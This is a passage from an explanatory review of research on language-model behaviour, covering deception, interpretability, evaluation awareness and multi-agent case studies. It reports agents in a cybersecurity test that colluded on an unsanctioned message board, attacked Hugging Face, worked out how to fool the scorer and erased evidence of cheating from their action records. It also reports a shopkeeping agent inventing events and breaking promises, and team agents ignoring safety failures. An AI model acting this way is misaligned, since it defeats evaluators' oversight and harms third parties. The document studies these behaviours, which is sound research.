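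Other examples of deception come from stories that researchers ask a model to act out, so it is unclear whether the model intends to deceive or is playing a liar as instructed. A prompt can also change what a model believes. If a model gives one answer in an ordinary conversation and another after reading a misleading document, it may be sincere both times. Smith and colleagues consider several ways to address these problems, including training models to deceive on purpose and looking for statements a model makes while believing them false, whatever its motive. They expect these to help, but each still requires researchers to work out what a model believes or wants.

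### What human analogies hide

Researchers who search for deception or flattery in a model have already assumed that a human category fits. Ibrahim and Cheng argue that this habit has spread through research on language models. They used a program to check whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it" where an abstract mentions a system or model. In a large archive of language research, the share of papers with at least one sentence where "he" or "she" fit better rose from 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2022. Papers on interpretability, the study of how models work inside, had some of the highest rates. The program measures only wording, and a researcher can write that a model "understands" a sentence without being misled by the word.

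Ibrahim and Cheng are therefore more interested in the assumptions behind the words. People work through hard problems in language, so researchers taught models to write out their reasoning, which greatly improved the results. But Hao and colleagues found that a model can also reason by feeding its activations back into itself without turning them into words. Developers also give models exams because people take exams, but these are poor at revealing weaknesses that no student has, such as the ones McCoy and colleagues found.

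The words developers use to describe a problem can also affect how they try to fix it. If they think of an over-agreeable assistant as a sycophant, they may tell it to be more independent, as they would tell a timid colleague. Han and colleagues' experiment suggests that such instructions can change how a model describes itself much more than how it behaves. Developers who call a model's false statement a deception may look for a motive instead of examining the training data or the effects of post-training.

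Persona vectors are a partial reply to this criticism. Chen and colleagues started with flattery, a concept from human psychology, and found a direction in the network that they could measure and change without giving the model any advice about its character. Ibrahim and Cheng credit human analogies with several advances and want researchers to keep using them alongside other approaches. The addition example supports their view, since a researcher who looked only for carrying the 1 would have missed how the model added.

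### How much of a network researchers can explain

The addition example was one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they explained only a small part of what the network did. Their replacement model reproduced the original imperfectly and took its attention patterns as given. Those patterns determine what information moves from one token to another, so the graphs did not explain why the network attended to one word and not another. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a person needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of only tens of words, and a user's conversation about ethanol could easily be longer.

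Some researchers have since become more optimistic. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the network's own units are mostly understandable and that researchers rarely need a replacement. Early examples, such as a unit in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, had discouraged the field. Cammarata blames these on flaws in the design of older networks and on weak tools. Almost none of the units in the last layer of one well-known early network were easy to interpret, but with ordinary improvements to the design, at least 99% were. Cammarata calls this October 2026 essay a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, predicting a reply also requires knowing how a great many units act together.

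Two leading research teams have stopped treating a complete explanation as their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described the change at Google DeepMind in December 2025. The team there now works on specific safety problems and measures whether its methods help. A year later, Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to break networks down into understandable parts and describe how the parts produce behaviour. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now favours work that can improve safety within about 18 months, such as finding the causes of particular incidents and detecting misbehaviour that doesn't appear in a model's written reasoning.

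Translating activations into words has proved more practical. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together, one to describe activations in writing and the other to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. A more accurate reconstruction implies that the description captured more of the information in the activations. Using this method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. Other methods supported these findings.

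The descriptions are often psychological, even though they come from inside the network. A statement that the model believes it is being tested doesn't identify which parts of the network produce the belief, but it can help an observer predict that the model will behave differently after release. The training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction, but some details may still be false, so researchers have to check them by changing the prompt or the activations. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now bases some of its product monitors on tools of this kind, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

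## Observations of deployed agents and groups of agents

Most of the experiments so far used short prompts that researchers wrote to test one thing. Companies now give agents tasks that last for days and involve tools, customers and other agents. Reports from this work can show what a model does over a long task, when mistakes cost someone money, or in situations that nobody thought to test. They can also record behavior that no experimenter would have planned to study, such as a shopkeeping agent promising to wear a blazer.

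A case report usually describes one course of events, with nothing to compare it to. If an agent starts misbehaving in its third week, the cause might be the length of the task, an odd message from a customer, or chance. Observers also explain the behaviour after the event, when they can make almost any motive fit. And people are more likely to report strange behaviour than ordinary behaviour, so a collection of cases is weak evidence of how common strange behaviour is.

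### Watching first, then experimenting

Some researchers want to study language models partly the way biologists study wild animals. Jane Goodall lived among chimpanzees for years and discovered that they use tools, although critics thought she interpreted their behaviour too personally. Observation in the wild can also correct results from captivity. The biologist David Mech helped popularise the idea of the "alpha wolf", then found that wild wolves lack the dominance hierarchies seen in captive ones. A model's behaviour in an artificial dilemma could be just as misleading about how it behaves in deployment.

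The proposal is to notice a behavior during long, open-ended use and then experiment on it straight away, which is much easier with a model than with a wild animal such as a wolf. Suppose an assistant gives the correct boiling point of ethanol, then abandons it when a user who claims to be a chemist objects. The user can go back to the point before the objection, send it again twenty times, and count how often the assistant gives in. They can then remove the claim to be a chemist, or soften the wording, and count again. Unlike a person, a new instance of the model doesn't remember the earlier trials.

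Experiments also have to suit their subjects. Scientists once concluded that humans were far better than other primates at recognising faces, after testing the other primates mostly on human faces. Giving a model a personality questionnaire and treating the answers as its fixed character may be a similar mistake, since the same model can write in the voice of many different characters.

Replaying a case is harder when the agent was deployed. A researcher can restore the text in its context window but not the customers and websites it dealt with, and the company may have withdrawn the model.

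### A shopkeeper's promises

Claudius, the instance of Claude that promised to deliver goods in a blue blazer and a red tie, ran a small shop in Anthropic's offices for about a month in 2025. It could set prices, search the web, keep notes and message customers. The night before it made that promise, Claudius cited a conversation with an employee who didn't exist and said it had signed a contract in person at the home address of the cartoon family the Simpsons.

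When staff pointed out that Claudius couldn't wear clothes, it tried to email Anthropic's security team. It then noticed that the date was 1 April. Its notes described a meeting, which never took place, where security staff explained that someone had modified it, as an April Fool's joke, to believe it was a person.

An observer who assumed Claudius believed it was human could have predicted much of what it wrote that morning. But the observer would have been wrong to expect the delivery Claudius promised, and could have learned this by checking which tools it had. Claudius's explanation of the episode was also unreliable, and Anthropic did not know the cause. The network may have switched from simulating the Assistant to simulating a human shopkeeper, as the persona selection model would suggest, but one run is not enough evidence to choose between this and other explanations.

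Claudius also broke a more ordinary promise. An employee asked why it gave staff a discount when nearly all its customers were staff. Claudius agreed this was a good point and announced a plan to end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. It could have kept this promise without a body, so the lack of one doesn't explain the failure. A customer would have predicted its prices better from its past prices than from its stated plans.

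### What OpenAI's agents wanted

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of cybersecurity skills. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but about 1,200 began communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

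According to The Decoder, an AI news site, OpenAI's early account was that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. But METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could trick it.

The agents' behaviour is part of the evidence. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. If they had only wanted a flag, they could have submitted it and stopped. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and believed that the scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in the wrong way. They spent days looking for ways around this check, which OpenAI had not set up. A mentalistic explanation is useful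 here because someone who knew how the scoring worked, but not what the agents believed about it, would have found their behaviour baffling.

METR also had AI systems label the reasons that 100 agents wrote down as they joined the attack, allowing several reasons for each. The systems labeled 97 agents as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or other agents' transcripts. They labeled understanding the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents, and finding solutions or transcripts as the main motive for about 30. METR thinks the two motives were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might want another's transcript for a purpose other than copying its solution. Many agents were also already confident that their own task was impossible, so searching for its solution would have been pointless.

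Neither motive explains why agents helped each other so much. They freely shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some ran experiments that risked ruining their own chances. An agent that cared only about its own score would have let others take the risks, though many of the volunteers believed the scorer would fail them anyway and may have thought they had little to lose. Helping peers was among the reasons labelled for 21 of the 100 agents. But an OpenAI researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, and they may have taken messages on the board as instructions. If so, a trained habit of cooperating would explain some of what looks like loyalty.

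The test also contributed. Its authors estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. An impossible task explains why an agent would look for a way to cheat. This explanation is compatible with the scorer motive, because the impossible task may have given the agent that motive.

Researchers could help separate these explanations by putting the same agents in the same position and convincing them that nobody would check their transcripts. Agents that were only trying to get past the scorer should submit the flag and stop, while agents with a habit of cooperating should go on helping the others. METR couldn't run such an experiment because OpenAI had shut down the internal model behind about 95% of the agents. The agreed scope didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour, although METR has argued, according to The Decoder, that investigations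 of such incidents should.

The labels also have problems. METR had too little time to check them closely, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the analysis, was also the underlying model for about 5% of the agents. Its analyses often adopted the point of view of the agent being analyzed. In one case, its analysis did not state explicitly that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious and deceptive.

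One of the agents' habits is easier to explain by training than by motive. They tried hard to remove evidence of cheating from the record of their actions, but made no apparent effort to disguise their written reasoning, where they discussed the cheating openly. A person destroying evidence would be unlikely to leave a written account of the plan in view. METR is unsure of the reason, but notes that OpenAI tries not to train on written reasoning, so the agents may have learned not to be concerned about a scorer reading it.

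### The lesson of the signing apes

Summerfield and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, warn against drawing conclusions about motives from episodes like these. They compare research on AI "scheming" (covertly pursuing goals that developers don't want) with 1970s attempts to teach apes human language. In the best-known anecdote, a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". Some took this as a new name for the animal, but Washoe may have been signing about the water and then the bird. Another project ended in disappointment when Herbert Terrace studied recordings of his chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of Nim's signs copied what a teacher had just signed.

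Summerfield and colleagues think that ape-language researchers relied too much on anecdotes, attributed human traits to apes too readily, and had no clear theory of what would count as language. They see the same weaknesses in research on AI scheming, and recommend proper controls, clearer definitions and more careful use of mental vocabulary.

Defenders of case reports can reply that an anecdote can show what is possible, even if it is poor evidence of what is typical. If agents have attacked a company once, developers need to prevent another attack, whatever the agents' psychology. Researchers can also rerun a model in the same situation with the suspected cue removed, which nobody could do with Washoe, the chimpanzee who was taught sign language. And some mental vocabulary makes claims easier to test. For example, the claim that agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts lets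 researchers predict what the agents would do if they learned otherwise, while the claim that they "schemed" predicts little.

Nim's teachers had unknowingly prompted his signs, and researchers sometimes prompt a model's misbehaviour by telling it to pursue a goal at any cost. This is less of a worry with the attack on Hugging Face, because the instructions limited agents to the specified flaw, and many wrote that the attack was outside their task. But the 700 attackers weren't independent observations, because nearly all ran on one model and they were reading each other's messages. One agent reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part.

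The criticism is therefore stronger against general claims about what AI systems want than against attributing to them a specific belief that explains many actions. METR's account of what the agents believed about the scorer is better supported than its ranking of their motives.

### Responsibility in teams

Many agents recognised that the attack was wrong, but in about 1,300 transcripts METR found only between three and six that considered telling a human, and none that tried. One agent decided that reporting exposed passwords was not its task.

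Something similar happens in people. John Darley and Bibb Latané called it diffusion of responsibility, meaning that each person feels less obliged to act because others could. In their 1968 experiment, participants heard what sounded like someone having a seizure over an intercom. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening.

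*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this concept explains an earlier result from *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged the other 73 at $500 each, the average would be $1,445.

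In one condition a single agent did the whole job, and in the other a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' detection rate for sepsis cases was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models.

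Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing sick patients, and tried to fix it. Agents in teams did these things less often. Some that noticed the problem said another agent should deal with it, argued that it didn't need fixing, or ignored it. The table shows how much each change to the team improved the share of cases caught, averaged over five models, and how much of that improvement was accounted for by testing the program, noticing the problem and trying to fix it.

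| Change to the team | Improvement, in percentage points | Share accounted for by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Use a single agent instead | 24.1 | 84% |
| Add a group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Make one programmer the safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Have the manager write a safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Safety lead and safety document | 31.8 | 62% |

The most successful single remedy was the safety lead, one programmer with the authority to change anyone's work. Human psychology suggests this remedy, because someone who needs help in a crowd does better to point at one person than to appeal to everyone. Neither telling every programmer that they were personally responsible nor requiring them to report concerns to the manager closed the gap. Having agents review each other's work, another familiar human remedy, was unreliable even when reviewers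 were told to look for safety problems. The safety document helped in a different way, apparently by making each agent more cautious in its own part of the program.

Diffusion of responsibility explained much less of the gap on a second task, in which agents built a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation. The three behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, a share that was not statistically significant, and a safety lead alone hardly helped. Combining the lead with the document still worked best overall. Mythos Preview, which had the largest gap on the sepsis task, had the smallest on this one, at 3 points. An observer who had seen a model work alone, or in a team on one task, could not have predicted how its team would do on the other.

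Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the team structures at random, but they only observed who tested and fixed the program, so even the 84% doesn't show cause. All five models were also versions of Claude. The paper mentions a simpler explanation, that agents may keep to their own part of a job because training teaches them to follow instructions closely. An agent told to write one part of a program may never consider who is responsible for the rest, whereas a bystander in Darley and Latané's experiment could expect someone else to help. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by giving an agent the same task instructions each time and changing only how many colleagues it is told it has.

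### One agent for each user

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, varied the size of the group, though the scenarios varied with it. They compared groups of agents working for different users, who had to share something, with a single agent that served everyone. In one setting, agents working for researchers shared a limited computing budget. As groups grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion of agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

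This looks like the bystander effect, and adding a leader helped here too. When the leader was told to put the most valuable work first, groups of four and eight agents did better than the single agent.

The same remedy, letting only a leader act, made almost no difference when personal assistants placed a group order. The final order often ignored one user's request, such as ordering only a side dish. The request had nearly always been sent, but in a third to a half of cases it had not yet entered the context window of the agent that placed the order. When Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed cases with software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, Claude Opus 5 respected the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% when they reran the cases without that change. Here, knowing how the software delivers messages was more useful than concluding, as a person might,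 that the agents were inconsiderate or had forgotten.

In a third setting, patients' agents tried to get urgent appointments at a full clinic. When a patient's details arrived over several calls and Opus 5 failed to book the patient in time, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end in 80% of cases, which suggests that poor communication was not the main problem. Opus 5 tended to offer a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. A set of instructions that included a rule against passing urgent patients on to any alternative raised its success rate from 71% to 95%, above the 84% that a single agent achieved without those instructions.

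### Groups of near-identical agents

People in a group have different habits, whereas a group of agents may be many instances of one model. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents that received the same warning kept avoiding the emptier road, which left the whole group worse off. More than half of the 240 human participants averaged under 60 minutes, but no agent did. People differed consistently from one another in their choices, which may be why they spread more evenly over the roads, although the experiment didn't isolate this cause.

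*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested the effect of shared input more directly. Groups of nine agents had to divide their requests between services. Each agent also received a random number, which was the same for all nine agents in some groups and different for each agent in others. For two of the models, the overall rate of choosing each service was nearly the same in both kinds of group, but groups with different numbers wasted less capacity. So someone who knew exactly how often one agent would choose each service could still mispredict the group if they didn't know whether its members had read the same text.
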